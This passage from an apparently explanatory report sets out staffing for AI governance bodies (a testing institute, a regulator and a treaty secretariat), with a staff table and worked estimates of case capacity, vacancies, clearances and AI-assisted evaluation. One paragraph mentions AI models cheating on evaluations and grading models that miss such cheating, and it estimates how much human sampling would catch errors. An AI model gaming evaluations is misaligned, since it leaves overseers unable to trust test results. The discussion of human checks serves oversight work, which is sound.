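| Biologists, cyber specialists and other domain experts | 13 | 6 | 4 |
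| Lawyers and investigators | 4 | 34 | 10 |
| Diplomats, liaison staff and translators | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Analysts who explain findings to decision-makers | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Management, hiring, IT and finance | 24 | 22 | 24 |

The new testing institute has 60 technical specialists, who make up a much larger share of its staff than at the British institute in 2025. The British institute also funds outside research, which takes non-technical staff. If the new institute's engineers were arranging contracts and booking interviews, that would suggest it had too few administrators.

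For the regulator, the balance between technologists and lawyers depends on how many of each a case needs. If a serious investigation occupies three technologists and four lawyers or investigators for a year, the regulator's 24 researchers and engineers and its 34 lawyers and investigators are enough for eight cases. Replacing ten of the lawyers with technologists would give it enough technologists for 11 cases but enough lawyers and investigators for only six. A regulator whose technical reports await legal review therefore needs more lawyers, even if its engineers lack the latest knowledge.

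The treaty secretariat in this example inspects data centres, so its largest group is specialists in chips, networks and tampering. It also needs translators who understand the technical terms, as the mismatched Russian and English texts of 1958 showed. A secretariat that only organised meetings would need far fewer engineers.

The type of contract also affects how many posts are empty. Suppose the testing institute gives 30 of its 60 specialists permanent posts, 20 four-year contracts and 10 two-year loans from universities. If a tenth of the permanent staff leave each year, it must fill about 13 posts a year. If hiring takes four and a half months on average, about five of the 60 posts will be empty at any time. If every recruit had to wait another year for a Top Secret clearance, about 18 would be empty. The institute should therefore require clearances only for the posts that need them.

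The testing institute should probably have a director who has managed research and a chief scientist who decides what the test reports conclude. A lawyer could more easily lead the regulator, and a diplomat the secretariat, as long as a senior technical colleague attends the meetings where they make commitments.

### When AI systems do part of the work

AI systems can write test code, run evaluations and sort through the results. Suppose a tester spends half of a five-day week on these tasks and the other half choosing what to test and judging the results. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the same output takes 2.75 days, so 35 testers can do the work of about 64. Choosing tests and judging results then take up 91 per cent of their time.

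An institute where AI has taken over the coding should hire more for judgement and less for coding speed. The coding tests that many technical employers use would mostly measure work that AI now does. A better test might be to give candidates a flawed evaluation and ask them to find out why the score is wrong. The institute would also need more security engineers, because faster testing means more experiments to contain.

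People would still have to check the AI systems' work. A model that grades evaluations could miss the kind of cheating the British institute found, or make other mistakes. If 1 per cent of the runs contain a serious error, a person who reads 300 runs chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The institute should also avoid using a company's model to grade that company's next model, because divestment and cooling-off periods cannot fix that conflict of interest.

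A body might need fewer analysts to explain technical reports, because lawyers and diplomats could use AI to help understand them. But officials who rely on an AI's explanation need to know enough to notice when it is wrong. A company that appeals a fine will also expect someone from the regulator to defend the evidence in court.

Training new testers may be the hardest part. People usually learn to judge evaluations by building and running many of them, and AI would take over much of that work. An institute could have its junior staff repeat some evaluations by hand, though this would use up some of the time AI had saved.
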